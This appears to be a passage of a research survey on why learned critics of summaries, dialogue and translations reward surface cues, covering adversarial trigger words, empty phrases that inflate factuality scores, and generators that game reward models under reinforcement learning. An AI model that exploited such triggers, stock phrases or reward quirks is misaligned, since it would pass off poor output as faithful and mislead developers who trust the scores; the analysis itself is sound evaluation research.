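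If a critic's scores and density were related only because both reflect faithfulness, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with faithfulness. With human ratings as the measure of faithfulness, that product is about 0.14 for both DAE (0.38 × 0.38) and FactCC, but the observed correlations are 0.76 and 0.59. Noise in the ratings makes these estimates too low, but the ratings would have to be very unreliable to account for the whole gap. Something besides faithfulness evidently links the critics' scores to density, though it may be a feature that accompanies copying, such as fluent, journalistic wording, rather than copying itself.

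Summaries made only of text copied from an article can also misrepresent it. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only extract text, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but leave their trash behind, so an Indian army team plans to collect waste there. One summary omitted the sentence about trash, which made the failed climbs seem to be the reason for the clean-up. A critic that checks one sentence at a time would find an exact match in the source for each sentence of this summary.

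Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Only 3.9% of the summaries had a reference that pointed to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection between statements. These are the two main ways a copied summary can fail to follow from its source, so a critic that measures only entailment would seldom be wrong to accept copied text. For the full range of problems, scores from FactCC, DAE and QuestEval (which compares answers to automatically generated questions) had little or no correlation with the human labels. These critics were not designed to find many of the problems, but a user who took a high score to mean that a summary was reliable would be misled.

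### Length and perplexity in dialogue

Durmus and colleagues found a similar pattern in critics that score replies in conversations. They compared the scores with two measures that ignore what the other speaker said, the reply's length and its perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. On one dataset of everyday conversations, scores from DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit replies and upvotes, had a correlation of 0.36 with length and only 0.03 with human ratings. On another dataset, scores from the critic MAUDE had a correlation of 0.37 with perplexity and 0.30 with human ratings.

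The scores of USL-H, a critic that combines several aspects of quality, rose with reply length on two datasets (correlations of 0.51 and 0.36) but fell with length on the third (−0.21). A fixed preference for long replies therefore doesn't explain all the results, and the correlation depends at least partly on which replies are in the dataset.

### Summaries that surface features cannot sort

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined newer critics, including some that score summaries by recent language models. They trained a small neural network to predict human judgements from surface features alone:

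- shared word pairs
- shared names and other entities
- similarity between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning
- the proportions of new words and new sentences
- the length of the source relative to the summary

The network was not trained on any of the test datasets. On document summaries, it did about as well as SummaC-Conv, QuestEval and UniEval (a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about text quality), and it did better than all three on dialogue summaries. It did worse than AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models trained specifically to check text against a source, and worse than GPT-4 prompted for a consistency score.

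They also used a shallow model to sort the summaries into easy, medium and hard, based on how well it could judge them from surface features alone. Every critic did worse on the hard ones. As with the hard subset of SNLI, some of the gap may come from examples that are difficult for other reasons.

In another test, the small network learned to predict each critic's scores instead of the human judgements. Its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the critics' actual scores, with the weakest correlations for UniEval and GPT-4. Being hard to predict does not make a critic accurate, though, since UniEval was also among the critics that the surface features matched or beat.

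### Factual corrections and harmless edits

Changing a summary and scoring it again gives better evidence than correlation, because the source and most of the text stay the same. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had labelled inconsistent and then corrected with minimal changes. They also had GPT-4 edit the inconsistent summaries in ways that should not affect consistency, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or substituting synonyms. A good critic's score should rise after the correction and hardly change after the other edits.

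Corrections raised the scores of MiniCheck, AlignScore and GPT-4 the most. SummaC-Conv and UniEval responded less to corrections than to harmless edits, and QuestEval did not respond to corrections on average. When one of these last three critics gives a revised summary a higher score, the summary's wording may be the reason.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most critics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. The effect was largest for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This result is consistent with a bias toward copied text, but part of the increase could come from how critics combine sentence scores. In the example from Laban and colleagues, the three sentence scores average 0.67. Adding a copied sentence with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.75, although the unsupported sentence is still there. Averaging would have this effect even if the sentence classifier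 were perfect. Ramprasad and Wallace also raised many scores with stock phrases that have no factual content.

Adding negation without changing the meaning, for instance by turning "mistakenly believed" into "did not realize", lowered all the critics' scores. We would expect this from the negation cue in NLI data. But the drop was especially clear for GPT-4, a general language model rather than a classifier trained on NLI labels, so annotation artifacts are probably not the only cause. Negation can make a sentence harder to interpret, and GPT-4 may sometimes have changed the meaning when adding it.

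*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the test with summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. UniEval's scores again fell after meaning-preserving negation on all three kinds of text. MiniCheck's scores were mostly stable but also fell after negation, especially on the court judgments. AlignScore had responded well to corrections in the earlier study, but its scores on the court judgments dropped sharply when the summaries were paraphrased or shortened.

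Mujahid and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the edits and an NLI classifier to check that the meaning was unchanged. Such a classifier may misjudge negation, so the check is weakest for the negation edits, which matter most here. They did not have people verify the edits, and they acknowledge that some may have introduced errors.

The amount of source text also affected the scores of the same summary. The researchers matched each summary sentence with similar sentences from the source and varied how many neighbouring sentences they included. For court judgments, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with no neighbours and 0.64 with two on each side. A filter with a fixed threshold could therefore accept a summary under one setting and reject it under the other. Without human ratings of these summaries, we can't tell which setting is more accurate. SummaC's scores changed much less, but that may mean only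 that it makes little use of the additional context.

### The prompted language model and its prior beliefs

GPT-4 was the most robust of the critics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. It responded clearly to factual corrections and, apart from negation, was fairly stable under harmless edits. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4's weakness as a critic is that it may judge a summary by what it learned in training instead of by the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 rate the factual accuracy of summaries without the source, and compared these ratings with its normal consistency scores. The two sets of scores had similar distributions. That alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 neglects the source, because a true summary of an accurate article should score well either way, and similar distributions can hide large differences for individual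 summaries.

They got more direct evidence from sources altered to contradict well-known facts. GPT models often relied on their prior knowledge when they judged whether summaries were consistent with these sources. The failure resembles the one Schuster and colleagues found in fact-verification classifiers, but it doesn't require a cue in the summary's wording. It is most likely to matter when a source reports something new or surprising. A summary that repeats the finding accurately could then score lower than one that replaces it with the conventional view.

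## Whether training-data cues match the words that fool a classifier

The critics' errors in the previous section often fit the cues in their training data, but researchers proposed the cues as an explanation after seeing the errors. A fairer test would list the words that go with each label in the training data, search separately for words that change a trained classifier's answers, and compare the two lists. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for SNLI and for a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. A *trigger* is a word or phrase that pushes a classifier towards one label on almost any input.

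### Triggers for SNLI classifiers

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues looked for single words to put in front of the hypothesis. Their program started with "the" and repeatedly replaced the current word with the one expected to most raise the probability of a chosen wrong label over a batch of examples. It predicted this effect from the classifier's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input alters the output. They searched with two classifiers, ESIM and DA. The table shows how DA labelled test pairs before and after they added a word.

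| Correct label | Word added | Labelled entailment (%) | Labelled neutral (%) | Labelled contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Entailment | sad | 0.5 | 94.2 | 5.3 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.1 | 10.1 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 0.0 | 29.0 | 70.9 |
| Contradiction | impress | 0.2 | 36.0 | 63.8 |

When "nobody" was added to the start of entailed hypotheses, DA classified 99.43% of them as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues then ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its PMI with each label and checked where ten triggers per label fell in that ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word.

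| Label the trigger pushes towards | Triggers above the 95th PMI percentile | Lowest percentile | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | 97 | nobody, sleeping, cats, aliens |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | 27 | joyously, vacation, siblings, adoptive |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | 22 | least, objects, near, conspicuous |

Three words with very high PMI for contradiction, taken straight from the data without any search, also fooled DA when placed in front of entailed hypotheses. Its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked".

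Wallace and colleagues smoothed PMI in the same way as Gururangan and colleagues, so some low percentiles may only reflect how rare the words are. The classifiers also started from pretrained word vectors, in which related words have similar values, so a cue's effect can spread to words that the training data hardly contain. "Adoptive", for example, may owe its effect to "siblings" and "brothers", which are near the top of the neutral ranking. If so, a list of cue words would miss some words but still point to the right topics.

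### How much the match proves

A high percentile is a fairly loose match between a training-data cue and a word that fools the classifier. "None" is at the 97th percentile for contradiction, but if the ranking covers roughly the 28,000 words that Gardner and colleagues counted in SNLI, about 800 words rank above it. Someone with only the ranking could not have told which of those words would fool the classifier best.

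Classifiers are also easy to fool on entailed pairs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small study that repeated the SNLI search, also tested hand-picked words, with no more than two candidates per test. "Except" reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from 91.0% to 5.1%, and "spaghetti" reduced it to 19.6%. The paper doesn't report the PMI of either word, but neither is an obvious cue, so the near-total failure with "tv" is less impressive than it looks. A better control would use ordinary words that are as common as the cue words but have low PMI.

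Entailed pairs break easily because an entailed hypothesis contains only what the premise supports, and almost any new word adds something unsupported. If "championship" is added in front of a sentence about a man running, "neutral" is arguably the right answer. The direction of the errors is better evidence for the cues. "Sad" moved entailed pairs to neutral and "nobody" moved them to contradiction, which are the labels those words are associated with in the training data.

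Negation words are a further problem because they can change a sentence's meaning. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, ran the same kind of search on a RoBERTa model trained on the fact-verification dataset FEVER. Many of the strongest triggers were words such as "nothing" and "nobody". They point out that a supported claim with "none" added in front may be refuted by the evidence, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

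They repeated the search with a second model that favoured words that kept the claim's meaning similar. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for each kind of claim, averaged over the ten best triggers.

| Attack | No trigger | Ordinary search | Search that favours similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims towards "refuted" | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Refuted claims towards "supported" | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

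Most of the damage to supported claims disappeared, so the ordinary search had probably relied heavily on words that changed the claims' meaning. One trigger that still did damage was "didn", a fragment of "didn't", which fits the "did not" cue that Schuster and colleagues had found in FEVER. But the check on meaning was imperfect, since it let through "never", which reduced the score to 0.05.

A search run on SNLI examples might favour SNLI's cues simply because the examples are full of them. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *MINIMAL* by searching without any data. They built artificial inputs from the words that made the classifier most confident of a label, then looked for triggers that worked on those inputs. Against entailment, they found "nobody", "no" and "mars", while a search on real examples found "nobody", "whatsoever" and "cats". When they built artificial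 hypotheses without premises, the search returned "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats".

The classifier evidently contains the cues, and anyone with access to its internals can recover some of them without the training set. But the match with PMI was again loose. The words in the artificial inputs had an average PMI percentile between 68 and 71 for their label, while words chosen at random would average about 50.

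### Why almost no word produces entailment

The search was much less successful against contradictions. The five most damaging words lowered accuracy on contradictions by an average of 8 percentage points for ESIM and 18 for DA, compared with 89 points for both on entailed pairs. When predictions on contradictions did change, they changed to neutral. "Joyously" reduced the share of contradictions that DA labelled as entailment from 5.1% to 0.03%.

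Both later studies tried specifically to turn contradictions into entailments, with little more success. The most effective word that Singla and colleagues found lowered ESIM's accuracy from 79% to 64%. Arockiaraj and colleagues lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 66.1% with "amusing". Neither study reports which labels the classifiers gave instead. "Amusing" looks more like a neutral cue, so the classifier may have labeled many of those pairs neutral too.

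Half of the triggers found for entailment rank very high by PMI, including "least" and "objects", which fit the workers' habit of making true sentences vaguer. These words were plausible cues, but they had too little influence to change the classifier's label, and PMI did not predict this failure.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the reason is word overlap, the entailment cue that the HANS test isolates. A trigger is the same word for every pair, so it can't raise the overlap with each premise. They did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by adding words from each premise to its hypothesis and checking whether the classifier then labels false hypotheses as entailments.

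Another possible explanation is that a false sentence usually stays false when someone adds a word to it, so a classifier that correctly compared the meanings of both texts would also resist these triggers. The fact-checking results have the same asymmetry, since no trigger did much to make refuted claims look supported. Both explanations could be true. If the classifier resists triggers because it compares meanings, a generator should also find it hard to fool when the classifier is used as a critic. If it resists only because a fixed word can't increase overlap, a generator that copies from the source could still get false sentences accepted.

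### Reading comprehension, where word associations fail

Each answer in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, is a stretch of words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose one wrong answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for every "where" question. They then searched for words to put around it that would make a model called BiDAF return that answer when the whole string was added to the start of the paragraph.

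To list the cues, they computed the PMI between the question type and the four words before and after each correct answer. The triggers only partly matched these cues. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word before the answers to "why" questions, and the trigger search found it. But the trigger for "who" questions contains "how", which never occurs within four words before an answer to such a question, and the trigger for "when" questions contains "evergreen", which never occurs within four words after one.

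They also built triggers directly from the ten words with the highest PMI, trying 20 random combinations for each question type. The table gives the percentage of questions for which BiDAF returned exactly the planted answer.

| Question type | Planted answer alone | Best combination of high-PMI words | Trigger found by search | Same trigger with its words shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
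| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 |

The high-PMI words hardly improved on the planted answer alone, except for "who" questions. In SNLI, by contrast, three words taken from the data had worked nearly as well as the best triggers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PMI, because trying 20 random combinations is a much weaker search than one guided by gradients. The last column suggests that word order is a more fundamental reason for the difference. Shuffling the words made the triggers less effective, most of all for "why" questions, and a list of single words contains no information about order.

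BiDAF also relied largely on matching the type of answer to the type of question, for example by picking a date if the question began with "when". A list of neighbouring words could not express this rule. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time for "why" questions. The shortcut could still come from the training data. If most paragraphs contained only one date, picking the date would usually be correct. But to find that cue, someone would have to think of counting suitable answers per paragraph instead of words.

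### What the comparison predicts for critics

A generator rewarded for entailment has to move its text towards entailment, the direction in which the single-word search failed. The strongest matches between cues and triggers, such as "nobody", are therefore of little direct use to it. But unlike a trigger, a generator can write different words for every source, so it can raise the overlap each time by copying. SNLI's cues therefore predict that the generator will copy, and perhaps that it will write short sentences with generic nouns. They don't predict a single word that makes any false summary look faithful.

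If contradiction cues such as "no", "never" and "nobody" lower the entailment score even in faithful sentences, a generator can raise its score by leaving out negative findings. A medical summary might then omit that a drug did not reduce mortality. A check for unsupported claims would miss this, because leaving out a finding adds no false statement.

The choice of score also matters, because some critics penalise contradiction more than they reward entailment. Such a critic can be fooled just by getting it to label a contradiction as neutral, and adding a single word can sometimes do that. Adding "impress" reduced the share of contradictions that DA recognised by 21 points.

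### Empty phrases that raise factuality scores

Ramprasad and Wallace (Byron Wallace, not the Eric Wallace of the trigger study) found something closer to a magic phrase for newer critics. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the fifth of summaries each critic scored highest, and used the results to build the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a second phrase themselves, varying the wording slightly between critics, which states that the summary or claim entails, or is consistent with, "the information the document discusses".

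The critics SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases alone over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The increase was often larger than the gain from replacing a small generator such as Llama-7B with GPT-4 or Gemini, so a developer comparing generators could mistake the effect of a stock phrase for real progress. The phrases hardly changed the scores from a GPT model prompted to rate consistency.

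The next table shows the example that Ramprasad and Wallace picked for each critic to illustrate the effect. The last column is the simple average of the claim's score and the phrase's score.

| Critic | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase | Average of the separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
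| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is what averaging would produce, so the phrase didn't make the claim look better supported in those two examples. Only the phrase's own high score needs explaining there. The scores in the SummaC-Conv and AlignScore examples rose by more than averaging would predict.

Part of the phrase's own score may be justified, because "The document discusses" claims almost nothing and is hard to contradict. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore recommend that critics also check whether a statement covers the source's main content. The second phrase's score is harder to justify, because a news article can't support a statement about the quality of its own summary.

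These results show that someone can fool the critics, but not that annotation artifacts are responsible. Ramprasad and Wallace took the first phrase from texts that already scored highly, a method that would find a useful phrase whatever caused the high scores. To trace the effect to the training data, they would have had to check whether such phrases are associated with the positive label in that data, and whether a critic retrained without those examples still overrated them. The four critics were trained on different data, so a shared artifact seems a less likely cause than the emptiness of the phrases.

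### Word preferences from before the critic's training

Comparing cues with triggers makes most sense if a critic's reactions to words come from its training data, and there is good evidence that they do for SNLI. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers without using a third classifier, DA-ELMo, which had different word representations but was trained on the same dataset. The five triggers they report against entailment still reduced DA-ELMo's accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.9% to about 1% or less.

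Reward models are less uniform. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or part of a word, and each model's vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The rankings from ten reward models differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. Differences in the preference data may explain some of this variation. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens. However, one-word answers to a single question are weak evidence of how a model scores ordinary text.

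*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of these differences to the language models from which developers build reward models. It compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. Early in training, the Llama-based ones favoured words about agency, such as achievement and control, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as warmth and belonging. The gap narrowed with more training on human preferences. But in one family of reward models, whose training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences. The study covers only two kinds of value and two base models. Still, a list of cues drawn from the preference data would miss this kind of bias, because it was there before preference training began.

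## What a generator does when optimised against the critic

A critic's mild preference for some word or format does limited harm when developers use its scores only to evaluate text. Once they use the scores to select outputs or train the generator, that word or format can end up in most of what the generator writes.

### How selection and training amplify a cue

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a generator that already writes acceptable text. Training rewards it for high critic scores and charges it for moving away from its starting behaviour. This charge is the *KL penalty*. Let π₀(y) be the starting generator's probability of writing output y for some input, π(y) the trained generator's probability, and r(y) the critic's score. Training looks for the π that maximises

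average r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]. Both averages are over the trained generator's outputs. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Consider the distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. The best generator under a KL penalty is therefore the starting one with every output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

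Now suppose that a cue adds δ to the score of any output containing it, and that the starting generator uses the cue independently of everything else that affects the score. The other influences then cancel, which leaves

odds of the cue after training = e^(δ/β) × odds before training

If 2% of the starting generator's outputs contain the cue, these are the percentages after training:

| Score added by the cue (δ) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
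|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 13 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 75 | 99.8 |

At a β of 0.1, the odds that an output contains the cue rise by a factor of 7.4 when the cue adds 0.2 to the score and by a factor of 148 when it adds 0.5. The KL penalty does little to prevent the second outcome. Raising the frequency of this single feature from 2% to 75% incurs a penalty of about 0.24, less than the 0.37 it adds to the average score.

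Selection amplifies cues too. Suppose each output has a 2% chance of containing a cue, and a re-ranker picks the best of 16 outputs using a critic for which the cue outweighs every other difference in score. The winner contains the cue whenever at least one candidate does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. With 64 candidates, the probability is 73%. However flawed the critic is, there is a limit to how much selection can change the output distribution. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence from choosing the best of n, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in the paper's experiments it moved the generator much further.

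The formula also shows why a list of cues in the training data isn't enough to predict what a generator will exploit. A correlation in the data may influence δ, but the cue's starting frequency depends on the generator, and the developer chooses β. If β is 0.1 and a pattern adds 1 to the score, its frequency would rise from one in 10,000 outputs to 69% of outputs. Real training may never reach that level, because the generator has to produce a pattern by chance before training can reinforce it.

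### Mislabelled examples

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied how flaws in a critic's training data lead to *reward gaming*, in which the generator gets high scores for poor text. They distinguished three causes: mislabelled examples, naturally occurring cues, and patterns that the data don't cover. They demonstrated each one with Sudoku, a puzzle in which no digit may repeat in any row, column or three-by-three block of a nine-by-nine grid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to supply the rest. The critic was a small classifier that scored each finished grid by the estimated probability that it was valid. Because a program can check every grid, the true quality of the output is always known.

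To imitate careless annotation, Pang and colleagues trained the critic on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but 500 of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid. Those 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. Only 0.05% of the labels were wrong, and the critic reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out data. Yet when given 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them.

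During reinforcement learning, the average score rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid at any point in training. The labelling errors that ruined the reward did little harm to imitation. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly.

This critic learned a very rare cue, whereas coverage seemed to matter most for the MultiNLI patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava measured. It probably learned the cue because the data contained no exceptions to it. Nothing else about the 500 grids suggested they were valid, so the critic could fit their labels only by using the final digit or memorising them.

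Someone inspecting the data could have found this cue. The test that Gardner and colleagues use for words gives it a z of about 22, far above their threshold. But the inspector would have had to think of the last position as a feature. A search over single symbols would have missed the cue, because every valid grid contains nine 7s. The skew would have been a reason to check the labels, but it wouldn't have shown that they were wrong.

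The amplification formula does not explain the collapse. A valid grid scores about as high as an invalid one ending in 7, and the starting generator should have produced valid grids far more often. The best generator under the penalty would therefore mostly write valid grids, but training evidently didn't reach it. Ending with a 7 is much easier to learn than completing a grid, which suggests that a cue's danger depends on both its score and how easily the generator can produce it.

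### Naturally occurring cues

In the next experiment, every label was correct. The critic learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones sampled at random. A valid grid never repeats a digit in its last nine, but 99.9% of the invalid grids did. Nine random digits would contain a repeat just as often, so this cue seems to come from how Pang and colleagues made the negative examples, much like the cues from automatic corruption in FactCC's data.

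The critic was 99.9% accurate on held-out data. The table covers the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Output | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat in the last nine digits | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Of the outputs without a repeat, 92.8% were invalid. The generator had little incentive to improve on them, because avoiding a repeat raised the score by 0.313 on average and being correct as well added only 0.016. At a β of 0.1, the formula turns these differences into factors of about 23 and 1.2.

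Non-repetition is also part of what makes a grid valid, so it was a legitimate feature for the critic to use. The fault lay in the data, which contained almost no invalid grids that passed this check, so the critic did not have to learn the others. Negation poses the same problem in NLI.

Pang and colleagues also studied a more realistic case, translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked up to five of the worst errors in each of many translations. A critic trained on these marks estimated the probability that each token was free of error, and the generator's reward was the sum of these estimates. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked. During the generator's training, the critic consistently scored ellipses close to 1, and they came to appear in more than three quarters of the translations. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 23.1 for the starting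 generator and never exceeded 21.0 in several runs of reinforcement learning.

Summing the token scores makes this reward especially easy to game. Inserting one ellipsis would add nearly 1 to the total if nothing else changed. With their β of 0.1, the formula would then multiply the odds by about 22,000. Replacing another well-scored token with an ellipsis would add much less.

### Which cue a run exploits

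When Pang and colleagues retrained the translation critic and the generator, the generator overused different expressions. In one run it overused "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data and which annotators left unmarked as an error about 95% of the time. One translation read that 66 countries had "been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus. In another run it overused "in accordance with".

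These results are weaker evidence for prediction than they first appear. Pang and colleagues knew the Sudoku cues before training because they had designed the data. They don't say whether they had identified the translation cues beforehand. They describe "conduct" and "in accordance with" as expressions they found in other training runs, which suggests that they noticed them in the output first and, at least for "conduct", looked up the label statistics afterwards.

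They also don't report how many equally skewed tokens no generator exploited. There may be many. The experts could mark at most five errors per translation, so most tokens must be unmarked. If 90% of all tokens were unmarked, "conduct" would be unmarked only 1.06 times as often as an average token, and the ellipsis only 1.09 times as often. A list of every token with at least that much skew would probably include the exploited ones, but also so many others that it would hardly help predict which tokens a generator would exploit. A fair test would rank all tokens by skew before training, then record how high the exploited ones had ranked.

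Counting single tokens may also miss what the critic overrated. In every example that Pang and colleagues give, "conduct" follows "been able to", so the critic might have overrated the whole phrase.

Some of the variation between runs probably comes from the critic. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models had nearly identical held-out accuracy, but two with different pretraining seeds chose different best outputs from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant replies. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the generator's text away from the reward models' shared training data. Critics that learned from the same cues can therefore reward different things in the generator's text,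 and inspecting their shared data would not reveal the difference.

### Patterns missing from the critic's data

A critic can also err on kinds of output that are missing from its training data. In the last Sudoku experiment, every training grid ended in 1, whether valid or not. The critic was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. After reinforcement learning, the average score was again above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

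The final digit is always the same in these data, so it carries no information about the label. Only the absence of the other eight digits predicts the failure, and that absence doesn't show whether the critic will wrongly accept or wrongly reject unfamiliar grids. A critic that rejected them all would have been less accurate than it should be, but the generator would have had no reason to write such grids. Someone has to score a few examples of the missing pattern to find out which error the critic makes.

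Pang and colleagues trained a generator to summarise a group of news articles, using a reward from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The classifier was 79% accurate, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two tokens.

A developer could easily have foreseen this risk by looking up the shortest length in the dataset. But missing data may not explain the failure. Pang and colleagues concede that an article may technically entail a nearly empty summary. If so, the critic's high scores were correct, and the reward failed because it measured only faithfulness. Adding two-token summaries with accurate faithfulness labels to the training data might then have changed little.

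The second case uses BLEURT, a critic trained on human ratings of translations. Only 58 of its 247,157 training translations were highly repetitive, meaning over 40% of their three-token sequences had occurred earlier in the same text. Very long translations were just as rare. Training a German-to-English generator on BLEURT raised its score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became steadily more repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty.

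On these long passages, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and translations with little repetition 42.3. The difference is so small that repetition probably didn't spread because BLEURT rewarded it. It may have accompanied some other change that raised the score, and nothing in the reward penalised it. Checking for obvious defects that the critic fails to penalise would have caught the repetition, which a search for features the critic favours would have missed.

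### An entailment reward that improved summaries

The best evidence that an entailment reward can work comes from Roit and colleagues. They started with a T5 language model trained to write one-sentence summaries of XSum's BBC articles. The critic was another T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, trained on the NLI dataset ANLI. The reward, given once at the end of each summary, was the log of the critic's probability that the article entails the summary.

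They gave the reward a weight of 1 − α and the KL penalty a weight of α, which is equivalent to a β of α/(1 − α). Because the reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability, the best generator multiplies each summary's starting probability by a power of its entailment probability. That power is nine under the weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and four under the stronger one (α = 0.2). A summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 gains on one with 0.6 by a factor of 38 under the weaker penalty and 5 under the stronger one. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 gains a factor of only about 1.4 even under the weaker penalty, so a generator has little to gain from perfecting a summary that the critic already accepts.

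Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles. They answered yes or no to questions about whether the article supported the summary, whether it covered the important points and whether it was concise. The other figures are automatic measurements on the test set.

| Measure | Before training | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed according to the critic (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
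| Supported according to people (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Covers the important points (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Coverage (% of words also in the article) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Human raters were much stricter than the critic, but under the weak penalty, their rating of support rose by 29 points and the critic's by 31. Nearly all of the rise in the critic's score therefore seems to reflect better summaries. The weak penalty, which allowed more optimisation, also gave better results than the stronger one on every human measure except comprehensibility, which stayed near 99% throughout. The two versions also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how varied the generator's outputs are, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

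The generator did not start copying from the article. Density rose slightly but stayed below 1, so the copied stretches remained very short. Coverage also rose, as expected when a generator stops adding words for things the article doesn't mention.

The summaries became shorter and vaguer. For the version with the stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's label changed between two stages of training, usually to entailment. In 27, the generator had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". In 16, it had changed the main claim, and in 8, it had swapped one participant or detail for another. A few cases belonged to more than one group.

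SNLI's workers also dropped details and chose broader words when they wrote true sentences, so the resulting cues for entailment would have predicted both of the generator's changes. But a sentence that claims less is more likely to follow from its source, so optimising against a flawless critic would have produced the same changes. A correct prediction from the cue list is therefore not, by itself, evidence of gaming. The human ratings suggest that most of the benefit was real.

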